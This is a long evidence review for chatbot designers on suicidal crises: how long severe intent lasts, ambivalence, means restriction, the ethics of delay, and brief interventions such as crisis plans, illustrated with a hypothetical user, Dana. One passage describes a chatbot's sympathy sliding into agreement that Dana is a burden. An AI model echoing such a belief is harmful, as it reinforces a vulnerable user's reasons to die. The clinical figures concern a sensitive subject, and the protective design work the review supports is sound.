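Here, "desire" and "intent" mean how far each is above the person's usual level. The numbers a and b set how strongly desire and intent are pulled back to that level, and c sets how much raised desire increases intent. In Coppersmith's study, b was larger than a, so intent returned to normal faster than desire did. Raised desire also tended to come before raised intent, but not the other way round.

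A person's current suicidal intent helped to predict their intent for only the next two or three hours, while their desire to die helped to predict later desire for about 20 hours. If desire suddenly rises, the statistical model predicts that intent will climb for two or three hours and that both will then take most of a day to settle. If Dana says at two o'clock that she no longer intends to act tonight, she may still badly want to die, and that desire could raise her intent again in the morning.

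The equations describe this pattern but don't explain it, and it doesn't hold at the highest ratings. In the full data, severe intent lasted about as long as severe desire. At moderate levels, intent faded faster, lasting 1.05 hours compared with 1.76 hours for desire. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a user's intent will drop sooner than their desire when both are severe.

### What an average of 1.4 hours would mean

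An average can hide a wide range. Suppose that the durations of severe states follow an exponential distribution, which means that a state is equally likely to end in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. The Markov model makes the same assumption. If the average duration is m hours, the share of states that end within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/m)

For an average of 1.4 hours and a wait of ten minutes (one-sixth of an hour), this gives 1 − e^(−0.119), or about 11%. The table shows the same calculation for other waits and for the study's two longer estimates.

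| Average duration of severe desire | Over within 10 minutes | Over within 1 hour | Over within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 hours (surveys close together) | 11% | 51% | 88% |
| 2.83 hours (all surveys) | 6% | 30% | 65% |
| 9.5 hours (surveys hours apart) | 2% | 10% | 27% |

This curve is illustrative, and real crises may not follow it. But even on the shortest estimate, about nine in ten severe states would last more than ten minutes, and about one in eight would last more than three hours. On the middle estimate, more than a third would last more than three hours.

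If the assumption holds, knowing when Dana's crisis began wouldn't help a chatbot guess when it will end. The expected time left at ten past one would be 1.4 hours whether her desire became severe at midnight or at one o'clock. People who write to a chatbot partway through a crisis are also more likely to be in a long one than a short one, because a long crisis gives them more time to write.

### Why ten minutes is too simple a rule

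A suicide attempt can have a long history even when the final crisis is short. For *The forever decision*, Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 adults in the Netherlands who had attempted suicide in the past year. Two had gone from suicidal thoughts to an attempt within 30 minutes, and about a quarter within a week. But most had considered how they would do it years before the attempt, with a median of six years.

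Some people who had attempted suicide called their attempt impulsive but planned. They had worked out the details long before, then decided suddenly after an event such as an argument with a partner. One woman decided an hour before her attempt, after a disappointing result on an intelligence test, but said, "The plan was ready for a long time." A safety plan could have helped her at any time in the years before. Simon's team had acknowledged that people in their Houston study who acted within five minutes of deciding might also have already known what they would do.

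The Dutch participants had unusually long histories. All but two were receiving psychological care at the time of the attempt, and 23 of the 27 had attempted suicide more than once. Heesen's team compared them with 30 psychiatric inpatients from a 2017 study by Millner and colleagues, all interviewed within two weeks of an attempt. The inpatients had also chosen a method years in advance, but their suicidal thoughts had become continuous a median of two weeks before the attempt, compared with two months in the Dutch group.

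Neither figure is close to the ten minutes that nearly half of the Innsbruck patients reported. Some of the difference comes from who took part, and some probably comes from how the question was worded. Someone who has thought about suicide on and off for years has to choose when the current crisis began, and a small change in wording could shift their answer by weeks. People may agree more about the decision itself. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, a 2026 interview study, 12 of 15 participants described the decision as sudden, even though many still had doubts.

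Perhaps most fast suicide attempts draw on old plans. The psychologists Jobes and Joiner have proposed that people may make a plan in one crisis, set it aside and quickly return to it in another. Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* by following 2,744 patients from American military clinics for a year. Fifty-two patients attempted suicide or came very close to it, and 30 of them said that their suicidal thoughts or planning had begun that same day or only afterwards.

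These 30 people were no more likely to have a suicidal past than those whose risk had built up more slowly. If old plans explained the speed, they should have been. About 70% had earlier suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 77% of the others, and seven of the 30 reported no earlier suicidal thoughts. Old plans therefore don't seem to account for every fast attempt, though the groups were small, a third of the original patients had no follow-up data, and the researchers asked about events only every six months. Some people have no past crisis for a chatbot to refer to and no reason to have written a safety plan.

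Some people's suicidal thoughts rarely go away. *Heterogeneity in the Course of Suicidal Ideation* followed 382 people for five years after a first episode of psychosis and found that about 7% had persistent suicidal thoughts. They were more likely than the others to attempt suicide at the start of the study and in each of the next three years. *Thinking About Suicide for a Long Time* (2026), a review of 40 studies, found that researchers have no agreed definition of persistent suicidal thoughts. *Digital phenotypes of real-time suicidal ideation* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2024) used phone surveys four times a day for three weeks to track 82 people with active suicidal thoughts. It found three patterns, which differed in how often the thoughts came, how strong they were and how much they varied. When an acute state ends, someone with persistent suicidal thoughts returns to a level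 that may still be dangerous.

A crisis can also return after a person gets through it. *Real-Time Monitoring of Non-linear Suicidal Dynamics* describes a patient who filled in a questionnaire every day. On day 87 she decided to attempt suicide, then remembered that it was her husband's birthday and changed her mind. Her clinicians thought she held off for the next four days probably because of good social contacts. But her sleep problems and her feeling of being a burden returned, and she attempted suicide on day 91. One case can't show how often crises return, but it does show that a chatbot could help someone through a night and still be wrong to treat the danger as over.

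### Memory and missing deaths

Nearly all the interval figures depend on what people remember after an attempt. For this reason, Deisenhammer and his team interviewed patients within three days of the attempt, but they warned that patients may still play down or exaggerate what happened. Someone who feels ashamed might prefer to describe the attempt as a sudden impulse. In Houston, most interviews took place within a week of the attempt, but some were up to 33 days later.

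A larger gap is that people who died can't be interviewed, and researchers disagree about how this affects the results. Simon's team thought that interviewing only survivors led them to underestimate the share of deaths that follow a quick decision. By contrast, *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, a paper on the causes of suicide, says that people who die by suicide have thought about it for weeks, months or years. *Delineating impulsivity-based pathways to suicide deaths*, a 2025 study, cites evidence that people who die by suicide are less impulsive than people who attempt it, but more impulsive than people in the general community.

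In the Japanese data, the hospital knew when suicidal thoughts had begun for 36 of the people who died. Of these, 16 (44%) had developed the thoughts on the day of the attempt, compared with about 60% of all the patients. This suggests that fast attempts make up a smaller share of deaths than of attempts, but still a large share. However, the main analysis left out 544 patients because the researchers couldn't establish when their suicidal thoughts had begun. Of those patients, 52 died, which is more than the 36 deaths in the analysis.

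According to the Harvard School of Public health, about one-third of the young people who died by suicide in one American study of police and medical examiners' reports had faced a crisis, such as an argument or a breakup, within the previous 24 hours. They may still have had a plan for years before making the decision in an hour, like the woman in the Dutch study.

### What a designer can infer

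A developer should assume that some users have only minutes. Dana had already decided when she wrote, so the chatbot's first reply has to be useful even if she never sends another message. Asking her many questions before offering help would use up time she may not have. About seven in ten of the Houston patients acted within an hour of deciding, so OpenAI's one-hour target for reviewing trusted-contact alerts would be too slow for many people.

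But the interval figures don't show what share of suicidal users will act within ten minutes, because the studies include only people who made an attempt. In the Innsbruck study, 74% of these people had acted within ten minutes of deciding, which doesn't mean that Dana has a 74% chance of making an attempt by twenty past one. She may be less likely to act at once than people who never stopped to write to anyone, though none of these studies tested that.

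For anyone who stays in the conversation, one to three hours is a better planning figure than ten minutes, and some people will need much longer. Safeguards have to last at least as long. If severe states last 1.4 hours on average, about three-quarters would end within two hours, which is how long it takes before Claude's crisis banner can reappear, but a new one could also begin in that time. Using the preprint's closely spaced surveys, Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that a person with moderate suicidal desire had a 29% chance of being at a severe level an hour later.

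Suicidal desire can stay high for most of a day after intent has fallen, so the next evening matters too. Most of the Dutch participants had planned their attempts for the evening, and several said their suicidal thoughts had built up over the day. If Dana is calmer by two o'clock, the chatbot has reason to ask about the next evening before the conversation ends, and to ask again if she comes back.

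A chatbot can't use these studies to determine when an individual user is safe. Coppersmith's team didn't record suicide attempts during the monitoring, so they don't know how the rapid changes they measured relate to attempts. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Coppersmith said that researchers need to learn more before anyone can give concrete advice about when to intervene. Until then, a developer can use the averages to decide how long support should stay available, but a chatbot shouldn't use them to decide that a particular user no longer needs it.

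## Whether getting through the worst hours saves a life

If Dana gets through the night but dies by suicide a month later, the delay has given her a month, which matters, but it has not saved her life. Some people assume this is the usual outcome because they think anyone who truly wants to die will find another way. If they are right, a chatbot that helps her through the night achieves little unless something else changes. But if most people who get past a crisis never die by suicide, that help could save her life.

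### How researchers measure ambivalence

Delay makes most sense if part of the suicidal person still wants to live. Edwin Shneidman, one of the first psychologists to specialize in suicide, wrote that ambivalence "occurs in almost every case of suicide." Kovacs and Beck (1977) tested ideas like this by asking patients who had recently attempted suicide to rate their wish to live and their wish to die separately. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had made their attempts with greater suicidal intent.

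Brown, Steer and colleagues (2005) turned the two ratings into an index in *The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live*. A clinician rated each wish as absent (0), weak (1) or moderate to strong (2), and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

index = wish to die − wish to live

Researchers interviewed 5,814 psychiatric outpatients about their wish to live and their wish to die, then followed them for a median of ten years. Forty-four died by suicide. Patients with a substantial wish to die and no wish to live died by suicide at about 6.5 times the rate of the others, though with so few deaths the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 15. The link held after the researchers accounted for past attempts, depression and other known risks. But the suicides came an average of four years after the interview, so the answers are a better guide to a patient's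 long-term risk than to the risk on a particular night.

Subtracting one wish from the other is also a poor way to measure ambivalence, the conflict Kovacs and Beck had set out to study. A person who strongly wants both to live and to die scores 0, and so does a person who feels neither wish.

Other researchers ask people to write down their reasons for living and for dying. Brüdern, Stähli and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons for living and dying in suicide attempters*, had 60 patients in Switzerland list up to five of each, typically two or three weeks after an attempt. Patients gave an average of 3.5 reasons for living and 1.9 for dying, although the team had expected more reasons for dying. Over the next two years, the number of reasons for living was not linked to suicidal thoughts or new attempts. Patients who had listed more reasons for dying tended to have stronger suicidal thoughts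 later.

That result seems to conflict with the psychologist Craig Bryan's argument that the lack of a strong wish to live drives suicidal behavior more than a strong wish to die does. The two may be compatible, because counting reasons for living gives a daughter and a favorite band equal weight. Patients with more reasons for living were also more likely to drop out of the Swiss study, which could have hidden a benefit. There is not yet a firm basis for telling a chatbot to strengthen the wish to live without also addressing the wish to die.

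*Suicidal ambivalence* (Teismann, Siebert and Forkmann, 2024) reviewed 28 articles published since 1977. The review found that ambivalence was common before, during and after suicide attempts, but that researchers had no agreed definition or measure of it. It also found large gaps in what is known about how ambivalence responds to treatment.

### Why the figures range from 41% to 94%

The highest figure comes from Harris and McLean's *The Internal Suicide Debate Hypothesis*, which used an online survey with 1,016 responses to study whether people argue with themselves about living or dying. Among those at risk of suicide, 94% said they had done so at some point in their lives. Many of those who answered may never have attempted suicide.

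Figures for the attempt itself are mostly lower. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, the 2026 interview study, cites earlier research in which 41% to 50% of survivors said they had felt ambivalent about dying when they made the attempt, and 36% to 43% felt ambivalent about having survived. But *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* (Macintyre, Mansell and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 888 people who had also attempted suicide, in which 85.4% were ambivalent about dying.

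How an interviewer raises the subject probably matters too. For *The end of ambivalence*, researchers interviewed 22 patients in hospital after an attempt, and 11 brought up their ambivalence without being asked. A direct question might have led more of them to mention it, but it might also have led some to describe ordinary fear as a wish to live.

The evidence therefore suggests that nearly everyone at risk has been torn at some point, but it doesn't show that 94% of people in Dana's position are torn at that moment. The more cautious estimate is about half, and it comes entirely from people who survived.

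### Doubts that go quiet

Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, suggest how a person torn between living and dying can attempt suicide without resolving that conflict. They divide the process into three phases. In the uncertainty phase, which can last from minutes to years, the person weighs living against dying. A decision to die starts the transition phase, which is usually short. During this phase, the person's attention narrows to death, and some people feel numb or detached. The action phase is the attempt itself, when fear or pain can bring the doubts back.

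In this model, people may push their ambivalence aside rather than resolve it before they decide, so an interruption can bring it back. Teismann and his co-authors give the examples of a ringing phone or a cat scratching at the door. A stranger who starts a conversation can have the same effect, and Samaritans' "Small Talk Saves Lives" campaign encourages people to start one.

The Iranian interviews fit this account. Of the 15 participants, 13 described ambivalence before the attempt, 7 during it and 10 afterwards. One woman said that when she decided, "all the doubts went quiet—not resolved, just … silenced," though she was still frightened. Another participant had prayed during the attempt for someone to come and help, and had never told anyone.

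So Dana may still have doubts when she writes that she has decided to die. Writing to anyone may itself be a sign of doubt, although none of these studies tested that.

However, the interviews are a weak test of the model. The researchers sorted what people said into categories taken from the model, and the model's lead author was on the team. Two of the 15 people interviewed did not describe ambivalence. The stories about ringing phones also come from survivors, so nobody can count the calls that made no difference. Teismann and his co-authors call parts of the model provisional and don't claim it can predict who is at high risk.

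### What happens to people who are stopped or survive

Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) is the best-known evidence that a suicidal crisis can end permanently. Seiden traced 515 people whom others had stopped from attempting suicide at an American bridge. By the end of the study, 94% were alive or had died of natural causes.

Seiden included people stopped at any time over more than three decades, up to 1971, and followed all of them only to the end of that year. Someone stopped late in 1971 therefore added almost nothing to what he could learn about long-term survival. The 94% is not the share of people who would avoid suicide for 26 years, although an article on PsychiatryOnline repeats the common claim that he followed people for that long on average.

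Although 94% of the 515 people were still alive or had died naturally when the study ended, stopping them didn't necessarily save all of that 94%, since some would have turned back on their own. The other 6% is about 31 people, and some of their deaths may have been accidents. If more than 31 of the 515 would have died that day without being stopped, then stopping them saved at least the difference. For example, if 131 would have died, at least 100 of those were still alive or had died naturally by the end of the study. Given how close these people had come, the number who would have died was probably well above 31, but nobody can know it. They also received more than a delay, because another person physically intervened and some may have gone on to receive treatment.

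Many other studies, most of them small, have followed people who went to hospital after harming themselves. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 of them. In the typical study, just under 2% of patients had died by suicide after one year, and about 16% had harmed themselves again without dying. In studies that lasted more than nine years, about 7% had died by suicide.

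The period after a crisis is dangerous. Owens and his colleagues estimated that between 0.5% and 2% of people die by suicide in the year after self-harm, which is 50 to 200 times the general population's annual rate of about 1 in 10,000. Comparing their one-year and nine-year figures suggests that about a quarter of suicides within nine years of self-harm happen in the first year.

These estimates are rough. Self-harm is a broader category than attempted suicide, so the review may understate the risk for people who meant to die. Many of the studies also recruited patients over a long period but followed them all to a single end date, as Seiden did. Some looked only at local records and so missed deaths among people who had moved away. The typical study of suicide in the first year scored 2.5 on a ten-point quality scale.

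Surviving an attempt might seem only to postpone suicide for people who still want to die. *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques et al., 2005) tested this using interviews with 393 patients at a Philadelphia hospital, most conducted within two days of admission. Of the patients, 35.6% were glad to be alive, 42.7% were ambivalent and 21.6% wished they had died.

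Over the next five to ten years, 20 of the 393 patients died by suicide. Eight were among the 85 who had wished they were dead (about 9%), and 12 were among the other 308 (about 4%). The rate was more than twice as high in the first group, though with only 20 deaths the size of the difference is very uncertain. But 77 of the 85 had not died by suicide by the end of the study, so a patient who tells a doctor the next morning that they wish they had died will probably not die by suicide in the following years.

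### When whole populations lose access to a method

All these studies leave out people who died at their first attempt, who may have been more determined than those who survived. National death statistics include these people and can show whether suicides fall when a common method becomes less available or less deadly, a change researchers call "means restriction".

Britain made such a change when it replaced its household gas with a much safer kind. The criminologists Clarke and Mayhew described the results in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988). Suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were still rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40% of the suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

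If everyone had turned to another method, which researchers call substitution, the total would have stayed about the same. Gas had accounted for more than 40% of the 5,714 suicides, or at least 2,286 deaths, and the total fell by 2,021. Suicides by other methods therefore did not replace most of those deaths. Britain changed in other ways over those 12 years, so the new gas may not explain the whole drop. Gunnell and colleagues reanalyzed the trends in 2000 and found that suicides by other methods rose in some groups, including younger men, which offset part of the benefit.

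Barriers at places where many people have died by suicide give a more direct test. In *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues (2013) pooled the results of several. Deaths at the protected sites fell by 86%. Some people went to nearby sites instead, where suicides by the same method rose by 44%, but from a much lower starting point, so the total across the cities studied still fell by 28%.

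Means restriction can also save people who try again. *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier* makes the pessimistic assumption that everyone a barrier stops will attempt suicide in another way. The researchers still expected fewer deaths, because people are more likely to survive some kinds of attempt than others.

A barrier or a safer gas supply can save lives by giving a crisis time to pass or by making an attempt less likely to kill. The British figures don't separate the two effects. A conversation can also give a crisis time to pass, but it makes an attempt less likely to kill only if it leads the person to move away from whatever they might use.

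The new gas and a chatbot also differ in whom they reach and for how long. The gas protected people without their cooperation, including those who told nobody how they felt, and it was still protecting them the next night. A chatbot reaches only those who write to it, and its influence may end when they close the app. The evidence from whole populations is a good reason to think that delay can save lives, but it can't be used to estimate how many a chatbot would save.

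### Whether ambivalence justifies stepping in

Even if delay would save Dana's life, she might object that the choice is hers. Stopping her for her own good without her consent is what philosophers call paternalism. A common defense of paternalism in suicide prevention relies on ambivalence. If Dana wants both to live and to die, someone who stops her is not overriding a settled choice.

Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, criticized this argument in a talk summarized in Uniavisen's *Ambivalence and Paternalistic Suicide Prevention* (2024). He points out that people often feel torn because a choice is hard, and that this doesn't make them irrational. Perhaps others should defer most to a person's own judgment when the choice is a hard one between things that matter deeply.

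In *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, Ventham and Coninx agree that ambivalence alone can't justify intrusive measures. They are responding to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who called ambivalence an illness of the will. Their main example is an academic torn between a job in Italy and her family at home. They argue that she would be less rational if she felt no pull towards one of them, because wanting incompatible things can be an accurate response when both have value.

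Another problem with the argument from ambivalence is that if doubt permits others to step in, they have less right to help someone who has no doubts. Yet in the study by Brown and colleagues, patients who wanted to die and had no wish to live were at the highest risk.

Cholbi thinks a better case for delay is that, during a crisis, someone who is severely depressed may be unable to recall their reasons for living or give them proper weight. Prevention then works as a "speed bump," giving them time to consider what they are missing. On this view, others may slow Dana down, whether or not she feels torn, because she is deciding without access to much of the relevant information. Cholbi has reservations about this argument too.

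Time to think may not be enough. Dana believes her sister would be better off without her. As Ventham and Coninx point out, a person who feels like a burden and tries to do what is best for others may reason their way towards suicide. Another hour alone could strengthen Dana's belief, but hearing from her sister might correct it.

Cholbi also sets three conditions for any paternalistic measure in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The person must be likely to attempt suicide, the measure must work better than one they would accept, and it must make their life as a whole go better. He argues that many measures fail at least one condition, because predictions of suicide attempts are unreliable and forced hospital stays can cause trauma and stigma or make it harder to find work. He also cites evidence that help works better when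 people consent to it, although those who accept help may already have been easier to help.

These are serious objections to sending police to Dana's door because of one message, but they have much less force against a chatbot that asks her to wait and keeps talking to her. She started the conversation and can leave at any time, so the chatbot is trying to persuade her, not force her. If it is wrong to ask her to wait, she loses part of a night, whereas wrongly saying nothing could lead to her death.

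That difference in consequences supports a short delay, but not an endless one. Someone could give Dana the same reason every night, and the repeated delays would amount to making the decision for her. The difference also doesn't excuse dishonesty. If the chatbot promised Dana that the urge would be gone in ten minutes, it would take advantage of her trust, because most severe states last longer than that. The chatbot can truthfully tell her that most people who survive a suicide attempt do not go on to die by suicide.

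## What a model can do to gain time

If a chatbot asks Dana to wait, it also has to help her through the wait. Clinicians have brief techniques for this, such as asking directly about suicide, calming the body and writing a short plan. Researchers have tested the written plan far more than the others, almost always with a trained person helping to write it, so the evidence is weakest for what would fit into Dana's first few minutes.

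### A written plan compared with a promise

Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk*, describe a randomized trial at Fort Carson, a US Army base in Colorado. The 97 soldiers who took part had come for an emergency mental health appointment. All had thought about suicide in the past week or had attempted it at some time. Each met a clinical social worker, who asked about suicidal thoughts and past attempts, listened supportively, gave them crisis numbers and referred them for treatment. The rest of the session depended on the group:

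- With 32 soldiers, the social worker asked whether they thought they could keep themselves safe if they went home that day. Clinicians call this a contract for safety.
- Another 32 soldiers wrote a crisis response plan on an index card. It listed their own warning signs, things they could do alone to feel less stressed, people to contact and professional services.
- The other 33 wrote the same plan, talked about their reasons for living and wrote those on the back of the card.

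Over the next six months, 3 of the 65 soldiers with a plan attempted suicide, compared with 5 of the 32 with a contract. One of the three soldiers with a plan died. After allowing for soldiers who dropped out, the researchers estimated the proportions at 5% and 19%. Soldiers with a plan attempted suicide at about a quarter of the rate of those with a contract (hazard ratio 0.24).

There were only eight attempts, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.96, and one more attempt among the soldiers with plans could have made the result statistically insignificant. The contract group also had more severe suicidal thoughts at the start. After the researchers adjusted for that, the ratio was 0.29 and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. They had hoped to recruit 360 soldiers, but the study closed for a year after staffing changes.

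Even so, *The Airman's Edge Project*, which describes a program that teaches crisis response planning to service members who aren't clinicians, presents the 76% reduction as an established fact. *Comparison of crisis response planning and treatment as usual* (2024) describes a larger trial, then under way, that could settle the question. The trial follows service members for up to a year and counts suicide attempts among its main outcomes.

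What happened during the session is more relevant to a chatbot. The soldiers rated their feelings from 0 to 100 just before and after it, and *Effect of Crisis Response Planning on Patient Mood and Clinician Decision Making* gives the averages.

| Feeling | Contract for safety | Plan | Plan and reasons for living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge to kill myself | 29.3 → 31.5 | 23.6 → 18.5 | 17.9 → 12.9 |
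| Agitated or on edge | 59.5 → 58.2 | 53.4 → 37.1 | 44.9 → 33.1 |
| Hopeful | 15.7 → 21.9 | 28.5 → 37.7 | 24.8 → 40.7 |
| Like a burden | 64.7 → 55.3 | 52.3 → 43.7 | 41.3 → 25.8 |

Writing a plan calmed the soldiers more than it reduced their urge to die, which fell by about five points. But that urge averaged less than 30 out of 100 before the session, so many of them were probably not at the peak of a crisis. The trial gives some support for writing a plan with Dana once the worst has eased, but it is weak evidence about what would help her at ten past one.

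### Asking and acknowledging

Dana has said that she has decided to die, but not whether she is about to act or already has. If she has already hurt herself, she needs an ambulance, and coping techniques would waste time. A chatbot therefore has to ask first, in plain words, whether she has hurt herself or is about to.

Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of whether asking people about suicide increases suicidal thoughts, and none found a significant increase. The studies did not test chatbots, but they address the common worry that a direct question will plant the idea of suicide or strengthen it.

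Rudd and Bryan (2022), in *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, suggest that clinicians ask in the interview whether a person's suicidal thoughts come and go from minute to minute or day to day. They also suggest asking the person to rate the wish to live and the wish to die separately, from 1 to 10. They drew these questions from earlier research but did not test whether asking them lowers risk.

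They would also have the clinician ask about the person's reasons for dying. A clinician can watch how the person reacts and stay in the room afterwards. If a chatbot asked Dana for her reasons at ten past one, she might spend the next few minutes alone, thinking of more reasons to die.

Acknowledging someone's pain is meant to make them feel understood, so that they keep talking and consider a suggestion. The Fort Carson trial can't show how much this helps, because all three groups received supportive listening. But the soldiers who got listening and a contract left almost as agitated as they arrived, and their urge to die hadn't fallen, so sympathy alone may do little for Dana.

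Sympathy can turn into agreement. Suppose a user named Dana writes that her sister would be better off without her. "That makes sense after everything you've been through" sounds kind, but she could take it to mean that the chatbot agrees. "You feel like a burden to her, and that must hurt" acknowledges the feeling without accepting the claim. The risk grows in a long conversation, where a model that matches her mood may agree a little more with each reply.

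### Steps built from survivors' accounts

In *I didn't wake up in the morning and think that I was …*, Whiteside, Richards and colleagues (2024) looked for techniques that might work in the last minutes before a suicide attempt. They interviewed 26 patients of a Washington State health system who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire.

Twenty-four said they had woken up that day with no plan or intention to die, and 18 had acted less than 15 minutes after deciding. These proportions are probably higher than among all people who attempt suicide, because the researchers chose people who had reported no suicidal thoughts.

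Many of the patients described weeks of strain and then a sudden trigger, often an argument, that set off the panic and narrowed attention Whiteside calls being "on fire." None had told anyone they intended to attempt suicide, and some said that reaching out hadn't crossed their minds. Some felt calm or relieved once they had decided, so a sudden calm in Dana's messages would not show that she was safe.

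From these accounts, the team developed the three steps of "Stop, Drop, and Roll," the Now Matters Now sequence:

- **Stop** making major decisions, including the decision to die, for 24 to 48 hours and until the stress is lower.
- **Drop** your temperature, for example with cold water on the face or a cold shower.
- **Roll** your eyes towards someone else's, make eye contact and ask that person to distract you.

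Cold water on the face triggers a reflex that slows the heart, and the team thinks this can lower intense emotion faster than mindfulness can. Eye contact may stir other feelings, and it means the person is no longer alone. The team cites physiological research for the cold water but hasn't tested whether the three steps prevent suicide attempts.

A chatbot would have trouble with each step. The team meant for people to practice the steps well before a crisis, so Dana would get little from hearing about them for the first time at quarter past one. Very cold water can be risky for people with some heart conditions or eating disorders, and the chatbot doesn't know her medical history, so it would do better to suggest a splash of cool water or slow breathing. It can't make eye contact, so it can only help her find someone who will, perhaps on a video call, since the team thinks another person's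 virtual presence may also help.

The team also suggests sleep, particularly for people who feel calm after deciding. A chatbot should be wary of this advice. If Dana had already hurt herself and hadn't said so, sleep could delay the medical help she needed.

### Waiting, and moving away from danger

Asking someone to wait can come close to a contract for safety, in which a patient promises not to attempt suicide. *Safety Planning*, a paper on preparing psychiatric patients to leave the hospital, found no evidence that these contracts prevent attempts. Patients may feel coerced and may hide their wish to die for fear of disappointing the clinician.

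A chatbot can ask for a short delay without asking for a promise. It could say, "Can we leave that decision alone for ten minutes and do one thing together?" If the ten minutes don't help, Dana can say so without having broken her word. None of these trials tested a short delay by itself, so the argument for it is based on how quickly suicidal intent can change.

Dana might agree to a suggestion just to end the subject. Rudd and Bryan have the clinician ask after each request how likely the person is to do it, on a scale from 1 to 10. If the answer is below 6, the clinician and the person discuss what might get in the way and change the task. A chatbot could do this in two messages.

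The best use of the first ten minutes may be to get Dana away from anything she might use to harm herself. Suicide deaths fell when whole populations lost easy access to a common method. Some of the people Whiteside's team interviewed said that seeing something they could use had triggered their attempt.

The chatbot doesn't need to know what the item is, and asking for details could make her dwell on it. It also shouldn't ask her to lock the item away, because she would have to handle it while her suicidal intent is high. It is safer for her to go to another room or leave the apartment, and for someone else to remove the item later. The Fort Carson plans had no step for limiting access to lethal means, so that trial gives no evidence on this point.

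### Recalling reasons for living

The soldiers in the third Fort Carson group listed their reasons for living, and the social worker asked them to tell a story about those reasons. Their hopefulness rose by about 16 points, compared with 9 for soldiers who wrote only a plan and 6 for those with a contract. Their feeling of being a burden fell by about 16 points, compared with about 9 in each of the other groups. These results are encouraging for Dana, although the third group had felt less like a burden to begin with.

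Doctors or psychologists who didn't know the soldiers' groups then assessed each soldier's risk and decided whether to admit them to a psychiatric ward. They rated the three groups as about equally likely to attempt suicide, but admitted only 1 of the 33 soldiers who had talked about reasons for living, compared with 11 of the other 64. The conversation may have helped those soldiers, or only made them seem better. Two of the 33 later attempted suicide, compared with one of the soldiers who wrote only a plan, so the trial provides no evidence that the extra conversation prevented attempts.

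A chatbot could easily do this badly by saying "Think of your family," which might sound to Dana like an accusation or remind her that she thinks they would be better off without her. Asking about one good afternoon with her sister would give her something specific to remember without requiring her to argue that her life is worth living.

### What larger studies of safety plans found

Safety plans resemble the soldiers' crisis response plans but include steps to limit access to lethal means. In the best-known study of them, Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) followed 1,640 suicidal patients from nine Veterans Affairs emergency departments. At five of the departments, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and later made follow-up calls, 3.7 on average in the preliminary data that Bryan and colleagues cite. The other four gave usual care.

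Over six months, 3.0% of the patients with plans showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of the others. If the plans and calls caused the whole difference, they prevented suicidal behavior in about one patient in 44. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients, so other differences between the hospitals may explain some of the gap.

*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (2025) mistakenly calls that study a randomized trial. It also cites a pooled analysis in which adults with safety plans had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behavior than adults without them.

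*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned participants to two groups. The researchers recruited 800 people at high risk of suicide in two American jails and followed the 655 who were released. Both groups received standard care and a year of monitoring. One group also wrote a safety plan with a clinician in jail and then received follow-up calls from the same clinician.

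People with plans averaged 1.82 suicide events per year, compared with 3.11 for the others, a rate about 42% lower. These events included attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicide-related hospital stays. But about the same share of each group had at least one event (55% with a plan and 53% without), and the first one came no later for people with plans. The difference in averages came largely from people who had many events. Of those with plans, 3.5% had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of the others.

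An earlier study of nearly 1,400 emergency patients shows a similar pattern. According to Brown University (2017), screening, safety planning and follow-up calls lowered the relative risk of a new suicide attempt by 20%, but the total number of attempts by 30%. Plans and calls may do more to stop crises from recurring than to get someone through the next one. If so, a plan would help Dana more next week than in the next ten minutes.

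The evidence for safety planning is weaker for young people. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. The studies were small and had a moderate to high risk of bias, so they may have missed a real benefit.

Trials of apps have not shown that software can prevent suicide attempts either. In *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* (2025), patients who used a therapy app did not go longer before attempting suicide than patients who used a comparison app. But their suicidal thoughts kept declining until week 24, while the comparison group's began to rise again after week 12.

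*Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults* (2026) reports a pilot trial comparing a safety plan alone with a plan inside an app. Suicidal behavior was rare in both groups and didn't differ significantly between them. Among 26 app users, those who opened their plan more often had larger drops in suicidal thoughts, though people who were already improving may have been more willing to open it.

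### A plan short enough for a crisis

Even a plan that fits on an index card takes time to write. In *Content Analysis of Warning Signs Identified as Part of Crisis Response Planning*, trained staff spent 20 to 60 minutes on each plan. They first asked each participant to tell the story of a recent crisis so they could look for warning signs in that person's own experience.

A five-minute version would have to skip that story, but it could keep one warning sign, one thing that helps, one or two people to contact and one way to stay away from danger. Dana should write these lines herself, as the soldiers did. A chatbot could write a neat plan in seconds, but she might not recognize herself in it.

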